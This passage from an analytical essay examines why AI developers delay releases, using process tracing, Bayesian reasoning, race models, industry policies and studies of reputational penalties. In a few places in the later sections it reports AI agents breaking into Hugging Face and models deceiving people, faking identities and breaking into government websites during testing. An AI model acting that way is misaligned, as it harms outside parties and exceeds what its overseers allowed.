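- An explanation has to pass a hoop test to survive, but gains little by passing. If Larkfield decided on the delay on March 3 and nobody outside the sponsor's office knew of the bill until March 20, the bill did not cause the decision. If Larkfield knew of the bill in February, the explanation survives along with most of its rivals.
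- A smoking gun strongly supports an explanation, while its absence does little damage. An example would be a message of March 3 in which the chief executive tells the release team to hold the model until senators have voted. If no such message turns up, she may have given the instruction in person.
- A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Suppose Larkfield's confidential plan states what would end the delay. If it names the senate vote, and Larkfield releases the model the day after the bill fails with the flaw still there, the bill was almost certainly the cause. If it names the repair, and Larkfield goes on waiting for the repair after the bill fails, the company's stated reason was almost certainly true.

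Collier notes that single tests that are doubly decisive are rare in social science, though several weaker tests together can achieve the same result.

How a clue should be classified depends on what the investigator already believes. Collier illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which one murder suspect is timid. If a timid man could never commit a savage murder, the suspect fails a hoop test and is ruled out. If a timid man is merely unlikely to commit one, the suspect's timidity is a straw in the wind. The dates in the Larkfield example have the same weakness, because a senator's aide might have leaked the bill. Mahoney, another writer on the method, points out that hoop tests and smoking guns become straws in the wind when there is considerable doubt about them.

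Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, would drop the four labels because evidence varies in strength by degree. They prefer to ask how probable the evidence would be if each explanation were true.

### The arithmetic of Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule turns those probabilities into a revised judgement. For two explanations, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

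The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other.

Suppose an investigator thinks reputation and conviction are equally likely to explain a developer's restraint, so the odds are 1 to 1. She then finds that the company also restrained itself where no outsider could see. She puts the probability of this at 0.6 if conviction drives the company and 0.2 if reputation does. (These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.) The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so the odds become 3 to 1 for conviction, a probability of 75%.

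The 0.2 is a guess and is easy to dispute. Managers who care only about reputation may fear a leak, or may use one procedure for every model because running two is inconvenient. If the probability under reputation is 0.4, the likelihood ratio falls to 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 and the probability of conviction falls from 75% to 60%. The evidence then raises that probability by only 10 percentage points instead of 25.

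Neither result is strong by the standards of Fairfield and Charman. They measure evidence in decibels, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and suggest treating about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000 to 1, as decisive. They calculate that a published illustration of a smoking gun, with likelihoods of 0.2 and 0.05, comes to just 6 decibels. A ratio of 3 is 4.8 decibels, so an investigator would need seven independent findings of that strength to pass 1,000 to 1. A ratio of 1.5 is 1.8 decibels, which would require 18 findings.

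Findings are rarely independent, however. If the same manager ordered hidden tests on two models, the second set of tests adds little to what the investigator learned from the first. She has to estimate the probability of each new finding given the earlier ones.

The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. A sceptic who begins at 4 to 1 for reputation and accepts the likelihood ratio of 3 against it will still favour reputation by 4 to 3. Fairfield and Charman suggest repeating the calculation from several starting points, or reporting only the likelihood ratio and letting readers supply their own odds.

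Leaving out an explanation can do more harm than a poor guess about probabilities. Staff pressure, for example, also predicts restraint that outsiders cannot see. Suppose the investigator gives reputation, conviction and staff pressure equal starting probabilities, and sets the probability of hidden restraint under staff pressure at 0.6. Conviction and staff pressure then each have a probability of 43%, and reputation has 14%. The odds of conviction over reputation are still 3 to 1, but the probability of conviction has fallen below 50%. This is why Fairfield and Charman want researchers to compare an explanation with named rivals rather than only with its negation.

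When a chief executive says that safety motivated a delay, the evidence is only that she said so. She might say so with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.8 if she is protecting the company's reputation. From even odds, her statement raises the probability that conviction explains the delay to only 53%.

Fairfield and Charman admit that such numbers are partly arbitrary, but they think the method can still help people find the source of a disagreement. For example, two investigators who argue about whether a company is sincere may discover that they differ only over how likely a leak was, and they can look into that. Bennett (2022), discussing the pair's later book in *A Seminal Achievement*, adds that researchers have to make these judgements anyway, and that Bayesian analysis makes them visible.

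### When several causes act together

Restraint often has more than one cause. In *2019 Addendum*, a supplement to his earlier article, Collier (2019) accepts that rival explanations do not always exclude one another. The practical approach is to ask, for each cause, whether the restraint would have happened without it. If Larkfield's managers worried about both the flaw and the bill, for example, we would ask whether they would have shown the same restraint without the worry about the flaw, and then whether they would have without the worry about the bill.

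- If they would have released the model in March without either worry, they needed both. The delay will end as soon as one of them disappears.
- If either worry was enough, the delay will outlast the loss of one. Removing the causes one at a time gives the misleading impression that neither mattered, so the investigator also has to ask what would have happened without both.
- If the flaw alone would have held the model until mid-April, it explains roughly a month of the delay, and the bill explains the other two.

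When several reasons were sufficient only together, O'Mahoney suggests treating them as one combined reason. Fairfield and Charman handle mixtures of two motives by forming five rival explanations, ranging from mainly one motive, through an equal mixture, to mainly the other. An investigator can then apply Bayes' rule to all five, though the boundary between "mainly" and "mostly" is hard to define exactly.

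Nobody can observe what Larkfield would have done without the bill, but an earlier release may offer a close comparison. If Larkfield found a similar flaw a year before, when no bill was pending, and shipped the model anyway, the bill probably influenced its later decision.

Complaints are also useful evidence. Bennett and Checkel argue that anyone who credits a norm must show that it stopped people from doing what they otherwise would have done. Their example is Nina Tannenwald's research on why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945. She found that presidents and their advisers chafed at the public's revulsion against the weapons. If Larkfield's sales managers resented the engineers' demands for more tests, the engineers probably had some effect. If everyone was content to wait, it is much harder to tell whether the engineers had any effect.

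Sometimes one reason serves another. A chief executive may guard her company's reputation because she believes a trusted company can do more to make AI safe. Reputation and conviction then both caused the delay, so it is more useful to ask what she does when the two conflict, for example when telling the public about a danger would embarrass the company.

### Comparing companies and dates

An investigator can also compare two similar developers that differ in one relevant way. If one sells to the public and holds back, while the other does neither, reputation becomes a more likely explanation. But Bennett and Checkel warn that such pairs seldom match on everything else. Two developers will usually also differ in their leaders, investors and products, so the investigator still needs evidence from inside each company that concern about customers led to the decision.

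Comparing one company before and after a shock holds more constant, since its leaders and staff are mostly the same a month later. The shock might be the defeat of a bill, a wave of layoffs or a rival's surprise release. Ideally, it changes only one possible cause of restraint. A rival's release is a poor shock because it shrinks the company's lead and may also change what customers expect. Companies may also act early if they see the shock coming.

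A second company can help separate the effect of the shock from other changes. Suppose Larkfield's average testing time falls from 60 days to 40 after the bill fails. At a similar developer that the bill would not have covered, it falls from 50 to 45. If whatever shortened testing by five days there had the same effect at Larkfield, the bill's defeat accounts for the other 15 days. That assumption is hard to check with only one company of each kind.

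Statistics can't add much more, because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose there are eight, and four of them face strong pressure from staff. If exactly those four restrain themselves, chance would produce that match only 1 time in 70. But if only three of those four restrain themselves, along with one of the others, chance would produce a match at least that good 17 times in 70, or 24% of the time. Developers also copy each other, so eight companies provide fewer than eight independent cases. Counting every model release as a separate case doesn't solve the problem, because the same leaders and staff make the decisions.

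The investigator may therefore have to report that two explanations fit a single delay equally well. Bennett and Checkel accept that good process tracing can end this way. The report is more useful if it names the document or event that would distinguish between them.

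## Testing competition as the explanation

Competition tends to destroy restraint when the first company to finish gains a lot, safeguards slow development and a rival is close behind. It can also produce restraint when customers, recruits or officials favour the more careful company and its rivals have to copy it. Because competition could explain either a pause or a refusal to pause, an investigator who names it as the cause of a pause should say which of these conditions held.

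### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) works out the pessimistic case mathematically. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so taking precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers never finish, so their precautions don't make the winner's AI any safer.

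If two teams have capabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and the weaker one has a safety level of zero, the weaker team's score is 0.5. The leader's score is 0.6 − s, where s is its safety level, so it can win only if s is below 0.1. Even at the highest safety level that lets it win, the chance of disaster is just over 90%. A leader with the same values but a lead of 0.4 could raise its safety level to just under 0.4 and still win, which would reduce the chance of disaster to just over 60%.

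The weaker team may keep some precautions, since a disaster would hurt it too. How many it keeps depends on how much it minds losing to a rival, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If enmity is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and the weaker team has nothing to lose by dropping its precautions.

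If enmity is 0.5, the weaker team does have something to lose by overtaking. Suppose the leader, again 0.1 ahead, chooses a safety level of 0.2, which gives it a score of 0.4. To overtake it, the weaker team must cut its own safety below 0.1, which also brings its expected value below 0.1. It does better by staying behind, where its expected value is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. In general, when the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can set its safety level as high as its lead divided by enmity, up to the maximum of 1, without giving the weaker team a reason to overtake, so halving enmity raises this level as much as doubling the lead does.

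Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three states of knowledge. For each one, they looked for an equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The table shows the chance of disaster their formulas give when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
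|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest state in every column. A team has more reason to cut its precautions if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close. Five teams are also more dangerous than two in every row, but more teams can be safer when skill matters much more than skimping on precautions. For example, if capabilities range from 0 to 5 and each team knows only its own, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 run a risk of about 1.3%, compared with 3% for two teams. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

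In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the state of ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now publish test results for each new model, so the bottom row probably describes the present better. A developer can use the rankings that customers consult when choosing a model to work out how cautious it can be without falling behind.

### How far to trust the model

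The model has a single finishing line. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that real developers may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead. They also doubt that being first is always worth much. A company that enters a market late can learn from the leader's research and wait until the regulations are clearer, and some studies find that these advantages often outweigh the leader's. If they do in AI, a company loses less by delaying than it would in the model. But even in a perpetual race, companies have a reason to hurry when the gap between them is small.

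Also, some precautions probably don't slow a team down. A reader of *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, objected that an AI has to be safe in at least some respects to be effective in the real world. For example, few customers will pay for a programming assistant that deletes their files. The objection is strong for reliability but much weaker for protecting an AI's weights from theft or stopping strangers from misusing it, because those precautions do little for a paying customer.

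The model is too optimistic in assuming that no outcome is worse for a team than causing a disaster. Askell and colleagues note that the harm often falls on third parties, and that a company may give too little weight to catastrophes that would cost more than it can pay. Such a company would cut its precautions further than the formula predicts.

An investigator can therefore use the direction of the effects but not the percentages, which aren't forecasts for any actual company. Restraint should grow with a developer's lead and shrink as its enmity towards its rivals grows. Enmity can exist without dislike. A developer that believes a particular rival is reckless will think that rival's victory nearly as bad as a disaster, which gives it a reason to take risks of its own. In the model, enmity is the same between all teams, but a real company might slow down for one competitor and speed up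 for another.

### When cooperation pays

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues argue that the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers make selling unsafe products expensive. They analyse AI development as a game in which two companies each decide whether to invest properly in safety.

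As an invented example, suppose each company gains 8 if both invest and 2 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it gains 10 and the other gets nothing. A company that thinks its rival will invest with probability p expects 8p from investing and 10p + 2(1 − p), or 8p + 2, from cutting corners, so cutting corners is always better. Now suppose that fines or lost customers reduce the gain from cutting corners alone from 10 to 6. Cutting corners is then worth 4p + 2, and investing is better if p is above one half. If a company that invests alone also gets 1 instead of nothing, investing is better if p is above one third.

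The example changes two of the five factors that Askell and colleagues identify: the gain from exploiting a careful rival and the loss from being careful alone. Cooperation also becomes more likely if companies trust each other more, gain more when both are careful, or lose more when neither is. Repeated competition helps too, because a company that expects to face the same rival again has to consider retaliation. Very rapid progress could remove that benefit by making the next round decisive.

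Companies can do all of this while still competing on their products, but somebody does seem to need to check that they do it. Askell and colleagues compare two American attempts at self-regulation, by nuclear operators and by chemical companies. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose penalties. If that is the reason, weak external accountability also weakens the cooperation that might have replaced it.

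### The race to the top

Anthropic's theory is that competition can raise standards. Amodei says the aim is to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies start to compete on safety. This can work only if outsiders can see a safeguard, somebody rewards it, and rivals can copy it.

Safeguards are often hard to see. Askell and colleagues compare AI models to aviation software, whose safety no passenger can judge directly.

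The reward depends on what buyers want. Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) call consumers socially responsible if they buy less from a supplier that behaves immorally, but also allow for neutral and irresponsible consumers. A company choosing a customer-service model may pay extra for one that rarely embarrasses it. A customer tired of refusals may prefer a less careful model, even if strangers bear the risk. Recruits can also reward a developer, as Anthropic claims they do.

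Developers are most likely to copy a competitor's safeguard when doing so takes few resources. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on February 24, commits the company to a "significant effort" to match a competitor's new safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

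The theory therefore predicts that safeguards will spread if they are visible and easy to adopt, but not if they are hidden or burdensome. The record so far fits this fairly well. When Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, Altman soon pledged the same for OpenAI. The pledge was easier to copy than the access itself, and OpenAI's agreements in November gave its evaluators less access. But the break-in at Hugging Face had given OpenAI a reason besides competition to invite evaluators in.

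Developers' safety frameworks suggest that they are slow to imitate one another. In the SaferAI comparison, the median company scored far lower than it could have by copying its rivals' best practices. Four leading developers have also changed their pledges to pause in the same direction, by weakening them.

### Evidence from other industries

There are too few frontier developers for statistical tests of this explanation, but there are enough garages. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 licensed facilities in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages could not compete by charging less, but they could compete by passing cars that should have failed. This pleased drivers and harmed people who breathed the exhaust. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return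 the following year, and a garage that lost a driver also lost valuable repair work.

The researchers counted the other facilities within 0.2 miles of each garage and found 1.6 on average. They then compared pass rates, allowing for each car's age, mileage, make and model, the year of the test and the neighbourhood. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Because 93% of cars passed anyway, that amounts to a little over one extra pass for every 100 cars that should have failed.

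Garages in busy areas might differ in other ways, for instance by learning tricks from their neighbours. The study is persuasive mainly because it tested cases where competition and other explanations predict different results.

- Some 442 facilities tested only their own organisation's vehicles, so they had no customers to lose. Nearby garages did not make them more lenient.
- The rules made it easier to hide a fault in cars from model year 2000 or earlier. Each competitor raised the pass rate of these cars by 0.25 points, and had almost no effect on newer ones.
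- Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch garages. Competition had no clear effect on their pass rates.
- New garages responded more strongly than established ones, by a further 0.22 points for each competitor. About 40% of new entrants closed within a year, so they needed customers badly.

Bennett and colleagues inferred the cheating from pass rates rather than observing it, and garages do not choose their locations at random. Still, it is hard to think of another explanation that fits all four results. Competition eroded standards even though the cheating was illegal and the regulator carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

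The closest parallel in AI is a safeguard that customers dislike, such as a refusal to answer questions about hacking. The parallel is weaker for safeguards that customers want, and AI developers can also compete on price, which may relieve some of the pressure to weaken safeguards. The result for new entrants suggests that standards may fall first at newer AI developers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all started later than Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and all three failed the latest AI Safety Index, though this may partly reflect how little they publish.

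Carmakers seem to have behaved much like the garages. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes how, after Volkswagen's cheating came to light, researchers combined data on cars' actual emissions with measures of competition, including the number of similar models a buyer could choose. Their mathematical models linked stronger competition to more cheating.

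Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, explains how competition could reduce ethical conduct without anyone becoming greedier. He assumes that owners value ethical conduct and will pay for more of it when they are richer. If one firm cuts its costs by employing children, it can lower its prices. Its competitors' profits then fall, and so does the amount of ethical conduct their owners are willing to pay for. Shleifer makes similar arguments about bribery, executive pay, manipulated earnings and the commercial activities of universities. The paper offers economic reasoning and examples, but no statistical tests.

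Shleifer concludes that public pressure works better on companies with comfortable profits, such as Nike with its valuable brand, than on companies that can barely survive. An investigator should therefore look at an AI developer's finances as well as its lead. A developer with the best model could still be unable to afford a delay if it depends on raising money every few months, while a rich company might tolerate being slightly behind. Shleifer is more hopeful about the long run, because competition makes societies richer and richer societies demand more ethical conduct. That may be true over decades, but it does little to explain a developer's decision about a model due next month.

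### Google's chatbots

Google announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but kept it from the general public. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on March 21, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared.

The race model predicts this. Google could wait with little risk while it seemed to be comfortably ahead, and its search business earned the kind of profits that Shleifer thinks make restraint affordable. ChatGPT showed both that a rival was close and that the public wanted the product.

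Concern for reputation could explain the same sequence. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Google executives had told staff the company had more to lose from a chatbot's mistakes than a start-up did. Once millions of people were using another company's chatbot that made mistakes, Google probably risked less harm to its reputation by releasing its own. The earlier delay may not have been restraint. Google may have been protecting its search advertising revenue, which a chatbot that answers questions directly could reduce, or the product may not have been good enough.

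Google's plans from before November 30 could help separate these explanations. If they already included a public chatbot for early 2023, ChatGPT changed little. If they included safety conditions for a release and Google dropped those conditions in December, competition is much more likely to be why the restraint ended. That would still not show why Google had held back.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

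In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety requirements, to say that it might adjust those requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

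The clause fits the prediction that one company's lower standards will lower another's, although it only permits OpenAI to lower its standards. OpenAI could also defend the clause without citing competition, because strict safeguards on its model prevent less harm once anyone can get dangerous help from a rival's model.

These two explanations predict different adjustments. Suppose a rival releases a model that helps users make biological weapons. The argument about harm would at most justify relaxing OpenAI's safeguards against that particular danger, not shortening its tests for hacking or weakening its protection of model weights. If OpenAI relaxed those as well, or acted before checking whether the rival's model was dangerous, commercial pressure would be the better explanation.

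### Anthropic's condition about its lead

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its unconditional promise to pause with a narrower one that depends on competitors. Under version 3.0 of its policy, if Anthropic has a highly capable model and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

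Under another clause, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every developer with such a model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay for as long as that takes. But Version 3.0 contains no commitment to delay in the situation that Armstrong and colleagues feared most, a close race against a careless rival.

The policy closely matches the race model's treatment of leads, and its clause on careful competitors is much like the conditional cooperation that Askell and colleagues recommend. Anthropic's main justification is also similar. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their influence. But Anthropic added that this situation had "not yet arisen". The company changed its promise because it expected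 pressure from rivals, so the change does not show that a rival had already forced it to do so.

Other explanations are possible. Anthropic also said that it could not yet specify which tests would show that a model had become dangerous, and that fixed lists of safeguards had proved too rigid. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member preferred responding flexibly over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". These reasons might reflect honest uncertainty about the science, or a wish to escape an inconvenient promise. Leaders who sincerely think the world is safer with Anthropic in front would have written the same clause.

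Readers of the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about how much had changed. One thought it would be odd to assume that an early promise to delay development "if needed" had an unstated exception for cases where rivals did not delay. But the same early text included a warning that voluntary commitments might be too hard to enforce across the board.

Later revisions softened the condition slightly. Since April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has stated that the company may also pause in other circumstances, and in the July version Anthropic promises to "strongly consider" doing so. The April addition, which the company described as mostly a clarification, allows a pause in a close race but doesn't require one.

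The condition is also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic judges for itself whether it has a significant lead. A company could judge its lead too small if it wanted to continue, or large enough if it wanted credit for a delay. The best evidence would be a written estimate of the lead, made before the decision. If Anthropic delayed a model while its own estimate showed a rival level with it, something other than a lead would have to explain the delay.

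### Antitrust law

Even if every developer wanted to slow down, an agreement to do so might be illegal. Antitrust law protects competition that benefits customers, and agreements between rivals to restrict output are suspect under it. A joint pause in developing or releasing models could look like such an agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also lists price fixing, dividing up markets and exchanging commercially sensitive information as possible concerns.

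Developers may avoid safe forms of cooperation because they fear an investigation, even if the fear has little legal basis. In 2024 Anthropic asked American regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination were allowed. In September 2026 Amodei still said that some forms of coordination on the pace of AI were "legally challenging" and needed government support.

Antitrust law therefore complicates the test. Two developers may fail to agree on a pause because they distrust each other, or because their lawyers advise against a pause they both want. But developers can also use the law as an excuse. An investigator can check for this by looking at how developers have already cooperated. Members of the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement in 2025 to share information, and the same year Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in a pilot exercise. If a developer takes part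 in such work and asks officials for permission to go further, its claim that the law stops it is more credible. If it does neither, fear of falling behind is the more likely reason.

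## Testing reputation with customers and investors

A developer that shortens its tests to keep up with a rival may lose customers if something goes wrong. If its managers expect that, fear for the company's reputation can keep them from shortening the tests, even in a close race. Economists have studied for decades, mostly in older industries, when this fear is strong enough to change a company's conduct.

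### When cheating pays

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler set out the standard model in 1981. Buyers cannot judge a product's quality before they pay, and no court enforces the seller's promises. The seller can make a quick profit by delivering something worse, but the buyers then stop buying. In the original model buyers always find out. If they may not, the seller behaves only when

gain from cheating < chance of exposure × future profit lost

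Suppose a developer could save $2 billion by skipping some safeguards but would lose future profit worth $5 billion if its customers found out. With a 50% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $2.5 billion, so the developer keeps the safeguards. With a 20% chance, the expected loss is only $1 billion, so it skips them. The expected loss equals the savings at a 40% chance.

The $5 billion figure depends on how heavily the developer discounts future profit. A profit of $500 million a year for ever is worth $5 billion at a discount rate of 10%. A company that is short of cash, or whose managers think the next two years will decide the race, might discount at 25%. The same profit is then worth $2 billion, so even if exposure were certain, the loss would only equal the gain. Reputation also fails to restrain the developer if most customers stay. Even at the 10% rate, losing a third of them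 costs it about $1.7 billion, which is less than it saved.

The model implies that a seller needs to earn more than its costs. If a price war removes the profit, the seller has nothing to lose by cheating, so buyers who want quality have to pay a premium. Klein and Leffler also saw money spent on a brand as a kind of deposit, because the brand loses its value when buyers leave. Anthropic has made a large deposit of this kind by presenting itself as the careful developer, so it would lose more from an accident than a company that had never promised to be careful. In its share prospectus, the company warns that its brand and business could suffer if it fails to manage safety risks, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

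### Who the victims are

The model assumes that buyers mind what the seller did. Several studies have tested this by measuring the reputational penalty, which is the business or value a company loses after misconduct, beyond fines and damages. The researchers measure how far the company's share price falls when the news breaks and adjust for the movement of the whole market, which gives the abnormal return. They convert this into dollars and subtract the fines, damages and other legal costs. The remainder is investors' estimate of the profit the company will lose because people no longer want to deal with it.

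Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott found in 1993 that lost reputation made up more than 90% of what companies lost by committing fraud, according to *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary of this line of research by the asset manager Mirova. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* reports a similar result for false accounts. It attributes about two thirds of the total fall in share value to lost reputation, counting the correction of an inflated share price separately. This reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties.

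The result for pollution was very different. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties. According to Mirova, the study covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured abnormal returns over two days around the first press report. Shares fell by an average of 1.69% when the first report was of an allegation and by 1.58% when it was of formal charges.

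| Misconduct | Main victims | Share of the loss due to reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Customers and other trading partners | Over 90% |
| False accounts | Investors | About 67% |
| Environmental violations | Strangers | About 20%, statistically indistinguishable from zero |

The last figure excludes cases that the press first reported when they were settled. In the 148 cases for which Karpoff and colleagues had data on penalties, the penalties averaged 2.26% of the company's market value, while the average loss in share value was 0.62%. Because the penalties were larger than the loss, these cases show no reputational penalty on average. Investors reacted to the size of the eventual fine or damages, but not to the type of harm or the cost of cleaning it up.

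This is probably because a cheated customer expects to be cheated again, whereas a paint factory that pollutes a river still sells its customers the same paint.

The sample ends before social media and before most investors paid attention to environmental records, so the reputational penalty might have grown since. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) tested this with newer cases. Share prices fell by less than before, and the reputational penalty was still insignificant on average. A few companies could still have suffered badly, but the average gives a manager little reason to expect that hers will.

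If reputation does so little to protect strangers, the law has to provide most of the protection, and it may do so erratically. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999), an earlier version of the pollution research, could explain very little of why some violators paid much more than others.

### Leaked data and public catastrophes

An AI developer that leaks its customers' files harms the people who pay it, so we should expect a large reputational penalty for leaks and a lot of care to prevent them. If its model helps a stranger make a biological weapon, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the company. The research on pollution suggests that customers would punish the company much less for this, at least until the law made such harm expensive for it.

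Reputation can also be too weak an incentive to prevent a catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than everything it has. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage to the public and destroy the company, whose future profits are worth $200 billion. The expected savings from the safeguard are $5 billion for the public but only $1 billion for the company. A company that cared only about profit would not buy it, even if it knew that every customer would leave after the disaster.

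But customers can sometimes learn from harm to strangers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an outside company. A business about to give similar agents access to its own systems could learn from the incident about what it was buying. Trevor Noren, an investment researcher quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), makes a similar point about investors. He says their more immediate question about misbehaving models is whether the companies can grow.

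I therefore expect reputation to restrain developers more from releasing agents that disobey their users than from releasing models that obey malicious users. When a terrorist uses a chatbot successfully, an accountancy firm learns nothing about whether the chatbot will handle its spreadsheets properly.

### A reputation that rivals share

Customers and officials may not distinguish between companies after an accident. Michael Barnett and Andrew King found that an accident at one American chemical company also lowered the share prices of others in the industry. They described reputation as a commons, a shared resource that any one company can ruin.

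Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that a serious incident involving "any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models were not at fault, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company also warned that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit.

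Shared reputation gives each company a reason to police the others but also a temptation to free-ride. Suppose a safeguard would cost one of five developers $3 billion. It would reduce that company's expected losses from accidents by $2 billion and those of its four rivals by $1 billion each. The industry would gain $6 billion for $3 billion, but the company that pays would be $1 billion worse off. Its rivals would want it to install the safeguard, but each would prefer not to install its own.

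Companies can get around this by sharing the cost, excluding careless companies from joint work, or asking for a law that binds everyone. The chemical industry, for example, set up its own safety programme. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei's November essay asked for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties. A careful company that feared its rivals' accidents would want such a law, but so would a company that hoped the rules would burden its rivals more than itself.

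If customers can tell developers apart, however, a company can benefit from a rival's accident. Claude gained users from ChatGPT after the Pentagon dispute, which suggests that the public can tell them apart at least sometimes. An investigator can check whether rivals' sales fall together after an incident or move in opposite directions, and whether the rivals then change their behavior. Research on pollution offers a design for the second check. *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers* looks at 55 prominent lawsuits against industry leaders and compares the chemical releases of 146 other companies before and after them. A similar study of AI could compare other developers' testing before and after July 2026. If they tested more, they might have feared for their reputations or feared being sued, so the investigator would also need internal documents to help tell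 which.

### Sales after the incidents of summer 2026

The summer's incidents offer a rough test of whether customers punish developers. The Los Angeles Times reports that, besides the Hugging Face break-in, AI models deceived people, created fake identities and broke into government websites during testing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic's prospectus cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous AI can do unintentionally.

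*Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German stock analysis, puts Anthropic's revenue at $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Quarterly growth therefore fell from about 147% to 47% in the third quarter, when the industry's troubles became public. Taken alone, this slowdown could be used to argue that customers punish unsafe developers.

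The slowdown has better explanations. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi points out that users disliked several of Anthropic's models, that Fable had problems with data retention, and that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Demand may also dip in summer. Only customers' reaction to the data-retention problem would resemble a penalty for carelessness, and that problem concerned their own data.

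thezvi also notes that Anthropic struggled in that quarter relative to OpenAI, the company whose agents had broken into Hugging Face. This is some evidence against a large reputational penalty for harming strangers. It is weak evidence, since OpenAI might have grown even faster without the break-in, and customers with annual contracts could not have left by September. A better test would compare contracts that came up for renewal before July with those that came up afterwards, separating customers who use agents from those who only use a chatbot. The first group had more reason to worry.

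Anthropic may care less about the public's opinion than about the opinions of a few large buyers. Two customers provide about a fifth of its revenue, and The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* says that observers widely believe them to be SpaceX and Microsoft. A fifth of revenue in the first half of 2026 would be about $3.3 billion. In 2025, when the two largest customers provided nearly a quarter, neither had a long-term contract. Anthropic commits most of its computing spending years ahead, so suddenly losing either customer would hurt. This makes the company sensitive to what those two want, which could be more safety or just a better model sooner.

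### How investors react

Share prices respond faster than sales, but researchers have little share-price data for most frontier developers. OpenAI was not listed on the stock market in July, so nobody can calculate how the break-in affected its share price. Shares in Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, react to too many other things to be a good substitute.

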